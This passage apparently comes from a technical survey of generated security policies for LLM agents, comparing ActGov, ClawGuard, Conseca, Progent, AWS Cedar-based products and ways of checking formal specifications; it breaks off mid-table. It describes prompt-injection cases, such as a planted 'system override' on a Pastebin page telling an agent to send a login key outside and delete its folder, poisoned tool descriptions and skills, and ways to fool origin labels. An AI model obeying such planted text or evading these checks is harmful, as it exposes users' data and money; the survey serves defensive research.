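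Rival defences did much worse than ActGov on AgentDyn. None of the four that Zhang and colleagues tried let any model complete more than 30 percent of the harmless tasks, and with two of them no model completed any. Results on AgentDojo were more mixed. A policy-based defence called Progent let DeepSeek-v4-pro complete 81.6 percent of harmless tasks, more than with ActGov, and 0.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

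The rules are tailored to the tasks used to develop them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the DeepSeek agent completed only 10 percent of harmless tasks. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, it completed 22.4 percent. Some rules are very specific, such as one that stops the agent from reading the bank balance after a payment unless the user's task calls for it, which would rarely matter outside a benchmark about payments. Even the main AgentDyn result may overstate how well the rules work, because the completion rates correspond to all 60 of the benchmark's user tasks, and GPT-5.5 had probably seen some of them while proposing rules.

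In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the human reviewers and ran five automatic rounds on half of the training data. The DeepSeek agent completed 53.3 percent of harmless AgentDyn tasks with rules proposed by DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only about 30 percent with rules proposed by either Qwen3.6-flash or MiniMax-M2.5. At most 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded with any of the three proposers. Weaker proposers made the agent less useful without making it noticeably less safe. These runs also used a different proposer, fewer rounds and less data than the main experiment, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the reviewers' contribution.

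### Facts that a language model still supplies

While the agent is running, a program applies ActGov's rules, and it computes most of the facts from the tool call and the log of earlier steps. A language model supplies four kinds of fact that require reading:

- the role of an argument's target, such as a payee, a calendar participant or a place to send files
- the argument's origin, such as the user's request, a trusted document, planted text or the model's own invention
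- whether the user's task requires checking a bank balance
- whether a calendar entry belongs to the task, resembles an attack or is unrelated

The model must choose each answer from a fixed list, and it can't allow an action by itself. But an attacker would want to disguise an argument's origin. Suppose a web page says that the user has already approved an account, and the model labels the account number as the user's own choice. The prohibition on planted targets then doesn't apply, and the program allows the payment.

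Zhang and colleagues describe ActGov as not relying on the underlying model to recognise malicious instructions, which is fair for the agent's own decisions. But ActGov labels each argument's origin, and applying the label "untrusted injected content" correctly requires recognising that content. The researchers acknowledge this step depends on the model's understanding of language. The test attacks came from general benchmarks and were not designed to fool ActGov's labels, so an attacker who knew the labels might do better.

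### Different ways to write and check the rules

In *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), people write the rules and a model writes the code that applies them. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes both a program and the formal conditions that the program must meet. In *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026), a model writes guardrails in plain English instead of code.

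| | GuardAgent | VeriGuard | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Rules, worked examples and two checking functions | A security request in English | 100 labelled conversations |
| What the model writes | New checking code for each case | A Python program, tests and formal conditions | Plain-English guardrails |
| What checks it | Whether the code runs | The tests, then a program verifier | Accuracy on labelled conversations |
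| What the model does at run time | Writes the code | Fills in the values the program needs | Decides whether a guardrail applies |

GuardAgent shows why code helps even when people have already written the rules. In a hospital benchmark, staff in three roles ask questions, and the guard must block any question that needs data the person's role isn't allowed to see. In one case, a nurse's question required both the medication and the diagnosis database, but nurses had no access to diagnoses. A language model that judged the question without using code wrongly included the diagnosis database in the nurse's permissions and allowed the question. GuardAgent's code checked the required databases against the nurse's actual permissions and blocked the question.

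With GPT-4, GuardAgent judged 98.7 percent of the hospital cases correctly, compared with 97.5 percent for GPT-4 without code. The gap was larger on 200 web tasks with six rules, such as no car rental without a driving licence. GuardAgent judged 90.0 percent of these correctly, and GPT-4 without code 82.5 percent. GuardAgent still missed a fifth of the web violations. It had particular trouble with a rule about films, music and videos, because it sometimes failed to identify requests that fell under the rule. In such cases its code can run without errors and still give the wrong answer. Nobody can review the code in advance, because GuardAgent writes it only when the agent is about to act.

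VeriGuard's program exists before the agent starts. A user might ask that the agent never send email outside the company. A model writes a Python function for this, then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It also writes tests and conditions. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove the statement

{C_pre} p {C_post}

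which means that if the conditions C_pre hold before program p runs, the conditions C_post will hold afterwards. Here, C_post might say that the answer is "deny" whenever an address lies outside the company. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

The proof checks the model's program against conditions the model also wrote. If the model forgets about blind-copy recipients in both, the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this and say the value of the verification depends on the user checking the conditions by hand. As in ActGov, a language model also reads the agent's text at run time to supply the program's inputs.

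The experiments don't show how much the proof adds to safety. On a benchmark of four kinds of attack, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard with any of four models. But none succeeded when a language model judged whether each action complied with the policy, either. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof. VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more of their tasks. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 completed 85.1 percent with VeriGuard and 68.3 percent with the judging model.

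The response to a violation also made a large difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tasks were completed when a violation ended the whole task. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised completion to 62.1 percent, but let 11.9 percent of attacks succeed. When the system also blocked the offending tool call, completion was 63.3 percent and no attacks succeeded.

Lattice moderates conversations, not tool calls. GPT-4o mini writes guardrails, tries them on simulated conversations, and then widens, narrows, merges or deletes them based on their mistakes. The only check on a change is that the F1 score must not fall. One run started with 23 guardrails, ended with 6, and cost about $20. On 652 new conversations, Lattice's F1 score was 91 percent, compared with 87 percent for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit.

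A score like this can show that the guardrails miss something, but not what they miss. The guardrails are readable, but they retain details from the examples used to write them. One on illegal and unsafe behaviour in general also covers withholding information from clients and unauthorised activities in prisons, which presumably came from individual training conversations. Lattice can keep revising its guardrails after deployment, and Broadhurst and colleagues report that this raised F1 from 86 to 93 percent on conversations about ethics. However, their published algorithm measures the gain on the same conversations it searched for gaps. Calculating F1 also requires correct labels, which real deployment data would lack.

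### The same wrong answer every time

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies fixed rules to decide whether an agent may use a third-party tool. One simple rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network. A program that applies fixed rules is predictable, but Ravindran and Deochake warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". People wrote ToolGuardian's rules, so any mistakes in them did not come from a model that generates rules.

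Ravindran and Deochake tested the rules on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. Each malicious tool was based on a harmless one and kept its description. With all the available evidence, including the source code, the rules rejected seven of the malicious tools and admitted the eighth with restrictions. They also rejected two harmless tools. One of these exists to let an agent run commands in a terminal, and the rules would reject it every time they were run.

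Without the source code, the rules rejected only six malicious tools but no harmless ones. The source code exposed more dangerous abilities, but the rules did not always distinguish harmless tools with such abilities from dangerous tools. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, applied a written version of the policy to the same facts and got the same totals, so at least part of the difficulty came from the policy and the evidence rather than from the method of enforcement.

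### Products that turn written policies into formal rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells two products of this kind. The first controls tool calls. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, March 2026) announced that customers could describe a rule in ordinary English and the service would convert it to Cedar, the permission language that Mondl and colleagues also used. A gateway outside the agent then checks every tool request against the rules.

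The generator receives the customer's description and the list of available tools. Its drafts expire after seven days, according to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, so customers need to review them and create policies from them before then. The service also checks each policy against the inputs that the tools accept, according to AWS's *CreatePolicy*. This should catch a rule about a parameter that doesn't exist, but not a refund limit of $5,000 that was meant to be $500.

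Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. If the generator omits a permission, the agent can't do part of its job. If it omits a prohibition, the agent gains access only where a permission was already too broad. AWS notes that customers can first run the rules in a mode that only records decisions, to see what they would block. A more recent addition covers rules about time, such as how often an agent may call a tool or which call must come first. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a model that translates whole policy documents into a separate language for such rules.

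The second product, Automated Reasoning checks, tests what a model writes instead of which tools it calls. A company might use it to check a chatbot's answers about parental leave against the staff handbook. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* describes how the service turns a document into logical rules and which problems customers should then look for, such as missing rules, contradictory rules, and rules with no basis in the document. An automatic report estimates how much of the document the rules cover and how faithful each rule is to it. The report also links each rule to the sentences behind it, so the people who wrote the handbook can check the rules without reading formal logic.

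Two examples on that page happen to show how small a translation mistake can be. AWS's example of a clear sentence gives parental leave to full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of service. Its example of a well-formed logical rule grants the leave when service is greater than 12 months. AWS doesn't present the rule as a translation of the sentence, but if it were one, it would leave out an employee with exactly 12 months. The rule is valid and contradicts nothing, so only somebody comparing it closely with the sentence would notice the mistake.

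Other gaps arise when the rules can't express a relevant fact. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may accept the claim as valid.

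## Permissions generated afresh for each task

Rules that developers set before deployment have to suit every task an agent might receive. An assistant that sometimes sends email needs permission to send it, and it keeps that permission even when a user only wants a summary of one document. If someone has planted an instruction in that document to forward the user's inbox, the agent can obey it. A policy written for this one request could let the agent read the document and do nothing else.

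Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a program or user should have only the privileges its job requires, and that the default should be no access. But coding agents routinely inherit their operator's access to files, passwords and the network, according to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time.

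A list of permitted tools is often too coarse. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) describes a banking agent whose user asks it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The agent has to change standing order 7 to 1,200. The notice also contains a planted instruction to use the same tool to redirect standing order 6, a Spotify subscription, to an attacker. A policy that only names tools must allow both changes or neither, so a useful policy also has to restrict the tool's arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would also limit how much data each tool returns and how much authority an agent can pass to a sub-agent.

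### Writing the policy before the agent reads anything

Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, but a language model can draft one in seconds from the user's words. Planted text can influence a model only by entering its input, and an email or web page enters the input only when the agent opens it. If the language model finishes the policy before then, the attacker can't influence the rules. The text may still fool the agent later, but a program will check the agent's next call against those rules.

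RoboGuard also isolates its generator, but from the user's request, because in its setting the user may be the attacker. The systems in this section are designed for a trusted user and untrusted data.

The isolation is only as reliable as the generator's input. A generator usually has to know which tools exist, and whoever supplies a tool writes its description, so a malicious description could reach the generator before the agent calls any tool.

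### One request through ClawGuard

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents built on OpenClaw, an open agent framework. In the paper's worked example, the user asks the agent to summarise the three most recent blog posts from a page on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, and save the result as summary.md in a folder called "reports".

Before the agent calls any tool, its own model receives the system prompt, this request and an instruction to write the smallest set of rules the task needs. The user can edit the draft and must confirm it. ClawGuard then adds baseline rules that people wrote in advance and that the draft cannot override. The combined rules look like this:

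| Kind of rule | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The Pastebin page | Hidden sites on the Tor network, among others |
| Files | The "reports" folder | The folder that holds the user's login keys, among others |
| Commands | Fetching web pages, reading, writing | Running shell commands |

The model supplied the permissions and the ban on shell commands, and the forbidden sites and folders came from the baseline. ClawGuard asks the user about any call that matches neither column and blocks any call that matches both.

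The agent first fetches the Pastebin page, which the rules allow. The third blog post contains a planted "system override" with instructions to send the user's private login key to an outside server and then delete the folder it came from. The agent obeys and proposes a shell command. ClawGuard blocks it because the task's rules forbid shell commands and the baseline separately forbids access to the key folder. The agent then completes the task by writing its summary to the "reports" folder, which the rules allow.

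Even this model policy is looser than it could be. The user named one file, but the rules allow access to the whole folder, so a subtler planted instruction could have made the agent overwrite last month's report.

### What ClawGuard stopped and what it cost

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on six benchmarks. Three of them plant instructions in web pages, emails and files. Recent models already resist most of these attacks, which succeeded at most 6.2 percent of the time without ClawGuard and less than 1 percent of the time with it.

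The other three hide instructions in tool descriptions and responses, or in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to extend an agent. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded without and with ClawGuard.

| Agent model | SkillInject (skills) | MCPTox (tools) | MCPSecurityBench (tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7 → 13.1 | 66.4 → 16.4 | 68.9 → 12.9 |
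| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.3 → 10.7 | 39.5 → 13.0 | 17.1 → 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.5 → 11.9 | 38.1 → 10.3 | 30.4 → 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.8 → 6.0 | 35.6 → 12.8 | 0.7 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 9.6 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

These large reductions can't all be credited to the generated rules, because ClawGuard also has its hand-written baseline, a filter that removes passwords and keys, and a model that inspects each skill before its first use. In these tests, ClawGuard also refused every call that would have needed the user's approval. Zhao and colleagues don't report results for the generated rules alone.

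Some of the attacks that succeeded needed no forbidden tool call. One skill for reviewing websites contained an instruction to skip the review for sustainable-energy sites and give them a high score. Another skill contained an instruction to favour natural remedies over medicines while editing a document. The agent used only the tools its task required, so no limit on tool calls would have stopped these attacks.

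When every request for approval was refused, agents kept 87.4 percent of their original success on harmless tasks overall. They kept 94.9 percent on coding tasks but only 78.5 percent on web tasks, which take an agent to more places the request didn't mention. When the user could approve up to three calls per task, the overall figure rose to 95.1 percent.

The size of the loss also depended on the agent's model. GPT-5.4 lost 8.1 percent of its success without approvals, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is probably because stronger models draft more precise rules.

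### A policy that stays fixed

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Google's Conseca, which writes one policy per task and never changes it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that revises its policy as the agent works.

| | ClawGuard | Conseca | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the generator reads | The system prompt and the request | The request, tool documentation, and details the developer trusts | The request and the list of tools, then also the results of tool calls |
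| Policy language | Lists of sites, files and commands in JSON, a common data format | Regular expressions (text patterns) for each argument, with written reasons | JSON Schema rules on tools and their arguments |
| Changes during the task | None, though the user can approve single calls | None | Narrower or wider |
| Who approves a widening | The user, one call at a time | Nobody, since the policy can't widen | A person, fixed rules, or an automatic yes or no |

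Conseca gives its generator more information than ClawGuard does. In the prototype, the trusted details included email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of any email. One test request was to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a policy that let the agent send email only from Alice, the user, to addresses at work.com, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy forbade deleting email, on the grounds that the task didn't involve deletion.

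The written reasons make the policy easy to review, but the patterns have faults. The agent couldn't answer an urgent message under the subject "Re: server down". The recipient pattern requires only that "@work.com" appear somewhere in the address, so an outside address ending in "@work.com.example.net" would pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a simpler language could avoid the complexity of regular expressions.

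Across five trials of 20 file and email tasks, the agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. A hand-written policy that allowed everything except deletion let it complete 12.2, and one that banned all changes let it complete none.

To test safety, they planted an email asking the agent to forward every message about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. With no policy, the agent did so even when its user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The generated policy let the agent complete almost as many tasks as the permissive hand-written policy did, and it blocked an action that the hand-written policy allowed. However, the prototype was small and the test used a single planted email.

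### When the task itself is in the data

Forwarding those messages may have been right if the user wanted the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Conseca's generator could not determine whether it was, because it never received the emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation, giving the example of a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. A policy written beforehand must either allow almost anything the manager might ask for or block most of it. The landlord's notice poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because the new rent appears only in the notice, where the attacker can also write.

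*Beyond OAuth* (2026) derives permissions from the wording of a task and leaves this problem to the user. If the task is to read a file and follow its instructions, the system stops the resulting calls and shows a permission dialog. If the user states the instructions in the request instead, the system allows the calls. This is safe, but the user has to read the file, which is part of the work they wanted to delegate.

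Progent can expand its policy during a task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks an agent to do the tasks on a to-do list that Alice emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the generator proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the generator proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the generator may then propose adding permission to send email.

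Z3, the solver that ActGov also uses, compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P and checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows. If the condition holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change is a widening and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. An attacker who fools the generator therefore can't widen the agent's permissions without an approval.

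The solver can detect that a policy has become more permissive, but it can't determine whether the user would want that. Alice's to-do list and the planted instruction both arrive by email and both lead to a request for new permissions, so a person or another mechanism still has to tell them apart.

### What the updates add

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy generator. People had written the rules that allowed harmless read-only tools, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. Without a defence, 39.9 percent of attacks succeeded. This fell to 2.5 percent when the initial policy stayed fixed and to 1.0 percent when the policy was updated.

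In the test with updates, the software approved every widening of the policy to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low figure depended on GPT-4o's judgement about what to add. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead this update step to relax the policy. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed to cause this, including a planted instruction to allow all tools, and report that these attacks succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary ones.

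Fewer attacks succeeded when the software refused every widening than when it approved them all. None succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every widening, but the researchers assumed that this person had strong security awareness and would not approve requests without reading them. Only 6 percent of updates were widenings, so that person would have had few to review.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 70.3 to 3.9 percent without hand-written rules. Rules the researchers wrote by hand reduced it to zero. Most of the attacks that succeeded without hand-written rules involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues think that even a person couldn't have identified these tools as malicious without knowing which tools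 to trust. The hand-written rules may therefore have done better mainly because the researchers had that knowledge.

How many harmless tasks agents complete with Progent depends on the benchmark. In these tests, they completed about as many with it as without it. But in the tests of ActGov, agents with Progent failed most of the harmless tasks in AgentDyn, the more open-ended benchmark.

### How often the policies grant too much or too little

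An attack can fail because the policy blocked it or because the agent ignored it. Newer agents ignore most of the attacks in AgentDojo, so the benchmark no longer separates good policies from loose ones. Sharma and colleagues measured the policies directly. They replayed the correct solution to each of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks and checked at each step whether the defence would allow various calls that the agent hadn't made. They tested 3,551 different calls in all.

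Each unneeded call has a weight that depends on the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible payment. The score for excess permission is

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls offered)

The researchers also measured the share of necessary calls that each defence allowed. The table gives results, as percentages, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies or judging the calls.

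| Defence | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Harmless tasks completed, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, with updates | 10.3 | 90.2 | 87.6 → 87.6 |
| Progent, initial policy fixed | 16.1 | 88.8 | – |
| AC4A (one generated policy per task) | 11.1 | 71.5 | 85.6 → 50.5 |
| CaMeL (a generated program that tracks where data came from) | 9.0 | 70.0 | 86.6 → 64.9 |
| Permission Assistant (a model judges each call) | 8.1 | 96.1 | 85.6 → 74.2 |
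| Claude Code auto mode (a model judges each call) | 30.1 | – | 92.4 → 89.0 |
| Tool names only, from the answer key | 35.5 | 100 | – |
| Exact arguments, from the answer key | 0.2 | 91 | – |

The generated policies are much tighter than a list of tool names but still allow at least 40 times as much as the exact list. In the rent example, Progent and AC4A both allowed the correct payment of 1,200, but they also allowed payments of 12,000, 0.01 and zero. CaMeL refused all four amounts, including the correct one.

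Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, yet agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. AC4A writes its policy from the request and the tool descriptions and never revises it, which may explain part of the gap. But Progent still allowed nearly 89 percent of necessary calls when Sharma and colleagues froze its initial policy, so a fixed policy doesn't have to be as restrictive as AC4A's.

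The two versions of Progent differ only in the update step, so comparing them gives the cleanest evidence on updating. Updates cut leakage by about a third without reducing the share of necessary calls allowed. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as generator, updates cut leakage by about a fifth. The gain came from narrowing permissions, such as limiting a tool to the file the agent had just found. But Progent sometimes narrowed them too early. In 16 cases, it allowed a legitimate call when the agent did its steps in one order but refused the same call in another equally valid order. Sharma and colleagues report no attack success rates, because AgentDojo's standard attack failed even against their undefended agent, so their results don't show how much of the gain would remain if the agent read hostile data.

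Small differences in leakage between the defences mean little. Three identical runs of AC4A gave 11.1, 13.6 and 9.6 percent, and the confidence intervals for Progent, AC4A, CaMeL and Permission Assistant all overlap. The benchmark's checks confirmed only 27 percent of the labels, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules for what a task needs. Auto mode's high leakage is unsurprising because Anthropic designed it to block destructive or out-of-bounds actions, rather than everything unnecessary for a task.

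Coding agents present the same difficulty with files. Yan, Weng and colleagues, in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026), gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks and had them write a policy for each one stating which files the agent could read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions. Frontier models both withheld access that the task needed and granted access that it didn't, according to the summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). Making such a model stricter or more generous overall would therefore reduce one kind of error but risk increasing the other.

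## How a mistake in a generated rule reaches the system it binds

In most of the systems described so far, the enforcer applied its rules correctly. The collisions that remained with AEGIS came mainly from perception errors, and RoboGuard's theorem would hold even if the generator left out a person. Mistakes like these occur before enforcement begins, and a reliable enforcer then applies the flawed rules as written.

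### From observation to enforcement

A generated rule depends on four steps. The system has to observe a hazard, the generator has to write a rule about it, grounding has to tie the rule to the right object or file, and the enforcer has to apply the rule to each proposed action. A hypothetical coding agent that must not delete customer data could still destroy it if any step fails. If the search of the project skips an external drive, no rule will cover the records on it. If the search finds every record but the rule forbids only the delete command, the agent can save an empty file over a record. Grounding can tie a well-written rule to a test copy of the "customers" folder and leave the real one unprotected. An enforcer that compares only the text of file paths will miss a deletion made through a directory junction, which gives the same folder a second path.

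Ravindran and Deochake could study some of these steps separately because ToolGuardian first turns evidence about a tool into a list of facts and then applies rules to them. The evidence limits what the rules can do. A record of a tool's calls to the operating system shows that the tool opened a network connection, but not whether it was making an ordinary request or sending out stolen files. The full set of rules gave the right decision in all 20 scenarios of a test. The researchers then removed the rules about combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside server, and the rules that check a tool's effects against its expected behaviour. Accuracy fell substantially, although the facts were the same.

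Blocking individual actions can also leave the task as a whole unsafe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, one of which tested agents that carry out transactions for users. In that study, the enforcer blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated this result.

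### What small error rates add up to

Consider an invented robot. Its sensors detect 95 percent of the hazards in a building, its generator writes an adequate rule for 90 percent of the hazards detected, and its software places 95 percent of those rules correctly. Even if the enforcer never fails, the share of hazards that the rules cover is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

About 80 percent of hazards have a working rule. A perfect generator would raise that share to 90 percent, but a better enforcer can't improve it.

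The multiplication is exact if engineers measured each rate only on hazards that got through the previous step. If they measured the three rates in separate tests, multiplying them assumes the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Real failures probably cluster, since an object that a camera can barely make out is also hard to name and locate. Coverage could be as high as 90 percent if the steps fail on the same hazards, but it falls to 80 percent if each step fails on different ones.

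The chance that a whole list of rules is right falls faster. Suppose that a generator writes 20 rules and that each is right with probability 0.98, which is slightly better than the best translation score Schön and colleagues measured. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If each generated rule has a 2 percent chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a list of 20 rules has about a 67 percent chance of containing no wrong rules, and a list of 100 has about a 13 percent chance. These figures depend heavily on independence. Errors could instead occur together, for example if the generator might misread a word that all 20 rules share. The chance of a faultless 20-rule list could then be as high as 98 percent. The average number of wrong rules in that list is 0.4 whether or not the errors are independent.

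### Why omissions last longer than overreach

People complain when a generated rule blocks harmless calls, but a missing rule leaves no trace, because the enforcer can't record a decision under a rule that doesn't exist. Running new rules in a mode that only records decisions, as AWS allows, therefore helps mainly to catch rules that block too much. The log shows each harmless call that the rules would block, but a dangerous call that they would allow looks like any other permitted call.

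People tend to fix the problems they can see. Suppose the rule protecting the "customers" folder also stops the agent from clearing temporary files there. After the fifth complaint, a busy administrator deletes the rule instead of narrowing it. The change looks like an improvement because the complaints stop and the agent finishes more of its work, and nobody complains about the missing protection. A series of such repairs can weaken a policy badly, even if each one seemed reasonable. One defence is to keep a list of forbidden actions, test the policy against it after every change, and reject any change that allows one of them.

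### What a guarantee depends on

Let R be the set of behaviours that the people responsible would accept, and let S be the set of behaviours that the written rules allow. A proof about an enforcer shows that the system stays within S, provided that certain assumptions about its sensors, software and surroundings hold. This is a conditional guarantee. It keeps the system within R only if

S ⊆ R

which means that everything the rules allow is acceptable. Omissions put unacceptable behaviours into S, and overreach leaves acceptable ones out. A proof about the enforcer can't establish that S lies within R, because R exists only in people's intentions. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, makes this point about software, where the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

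Researchers use "sound" for opposite properties of a specification. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) call a specification sound if everything it accepts is correct, whereas Lahiri calls it sound if it accepts everything that is correct.

Human experts also get specifications wrong. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) cites an earlier study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some of them caused by incorrect or incomplete specifications. A valid proof is still useful, because engineers then know that any remaining danger must come from the rules or the assumptions.

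### Automatic checks on a rule

Software can test a generated rule in several ways before anyone relies on it.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Rules that together forbid every action, or that require and forbid the same step | A consistent set of rules that omits a hazard |
| Rules that can never apply | A rule about a folder that doesn't exist, or with a condition that is never true | A rule that applies to the wrong thing |
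| Counterexample search | An action that the rules allow but a stated requirement forbids | A requirement nobody stated, or a fact missing from the model |
| Known good and bad cases | Overreach on the good cases, omissions on the bad ones | Mistakes that show up only in other situations |
| Deliberate small changes | A rule so loose that a harmful change makes no difference | A hazard that none of the changes produces |
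| Translation back into ordinary language | Reversed conditions, wrong names, lost exceptions | A hazard missing from the original instruction |

A contradiction is the easiest fault to find, since a solver only has to show that no action satisfies all the rules at once. But an empty list of rules would also pass this check, so passing it is weak evidence that the rules are correct.

A rule that never applies can appear to work. For example, if the generator misspells a folder's name, the agent can never break the rule, so the checker reports no violations. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such empty passes can inflate results. Models wrote descriptions of computer systems in TLA+, a formal language for systems with many interacting parts, and a program then explored every state each system could reach. On one fixed set of outputs, 10.0 percent passed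 this check, but only 1.7 percent passed when the system also had to leave its starting state and the property being tested had to rule something out.

A counterexample search like ActGov's can cover every case within its model. If it finds a counterexample, either the rules or the stated requirement must change. If a proof attempt fails, the fault may lie with the rule or with the prover. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts write specifications for 164 short programming problems in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* Models then tried to prove that each specification accepted the known correct results. The best prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved all of a problem's cases for only 30.49 percent of the specifications. Since experts had written and reviewed them, most of the failures were probably the prover's. An engineer who discarded every rule that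 a model couldn't verify would discard many good ones.

Testing a specification on known cases avoids the need for proofs, but the bad cases matter as much as the good ones. Agarwal and colleagues describe a program that must find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A specification might require only that the number appear at the returned position. Tests on correct answers can't expose this fault, because the specification accepts all of them. A test that offers position 3 for a number that also appears at position 1 does expose it, because the specification wrongly accepts that answer too. For their 581 problems, the researchers took many of the bad cases from "hacks", inputs that programming contestants devised to break one another's programs. An organisation that generates safety rules could use its records of accidents and near misses in the same way. As *Spec-Harness*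 (2026) points out, failed cases also help with repairs, whereas a verifier's verdict or a single overall score doesn't show which part of a specification is inadequate.

When nobody has collected bad cases to test a specification against, deliberately altering a program can supply them. MutDafny inserts small errors into a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be too loose. In one example, a program returns the elements that two lists share, and its specification requires every returned element to be in both lists. Amaral and colleagues deleted the lines that add elements to the result, and the program still passed even though it now always returned an empty list. To fix the specification, they also required every shared element to appear in the result. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers had labelled a specification with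 the same flaw "strong".

Amaral and colleagues applied MutDafny to 794 programs, examined 284 of the undetected changes by hand and found five weak specifications. Much of this work is unproductive because some changes don't affect what the program does, so no specification could detect them. An earlier tool, IronSpec, instead makes the specification stricter and checks whether the program still passes. If it does, the original specification was looser than it needed to be. IronSpec found two faults in 14 methods. An engineer could test an agent's rules in both ways, by changing "delete" to "overwrite" in a forbidden action and by tightening a rule to see whether harmless work is still allowed.

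In back-translation, a model that hasn't seen the original instruction translates the formal rule into English, and a person or another model compares the translation with the instruction. This should expose large errors, but a fluent translation can hide small ones. For example, a rule that requires more than 12 months of service might be translated as "12 months or more". A model doing the comparison can also miss mistakes. In a similar task, Agarwal and colleagues had gpt5.3-codex judge whether its own specifications were right, and it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong.

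Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder, which shows the user examples instead of a paraphrase. It looks for inputs on which different readings of a request give different results. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. By answering "no", the user specifies that duplicates should be dropped, without having to read any formal language.

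### How often models write what people meant

Researchers can measure the gap between S and R most directly for program specifications, because they often know what the program should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models 903 faulty C programs and their requirements without mentioning the faults. A faithful specification should make verification of these programs fail. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) tested GPT-4o's specifications on sample inputs and then had a verifier check all inputs. The table compares the percentages from a looser and a stricter test in each of five studies.

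| Study | Model | Looser test | Passed | Stricter test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
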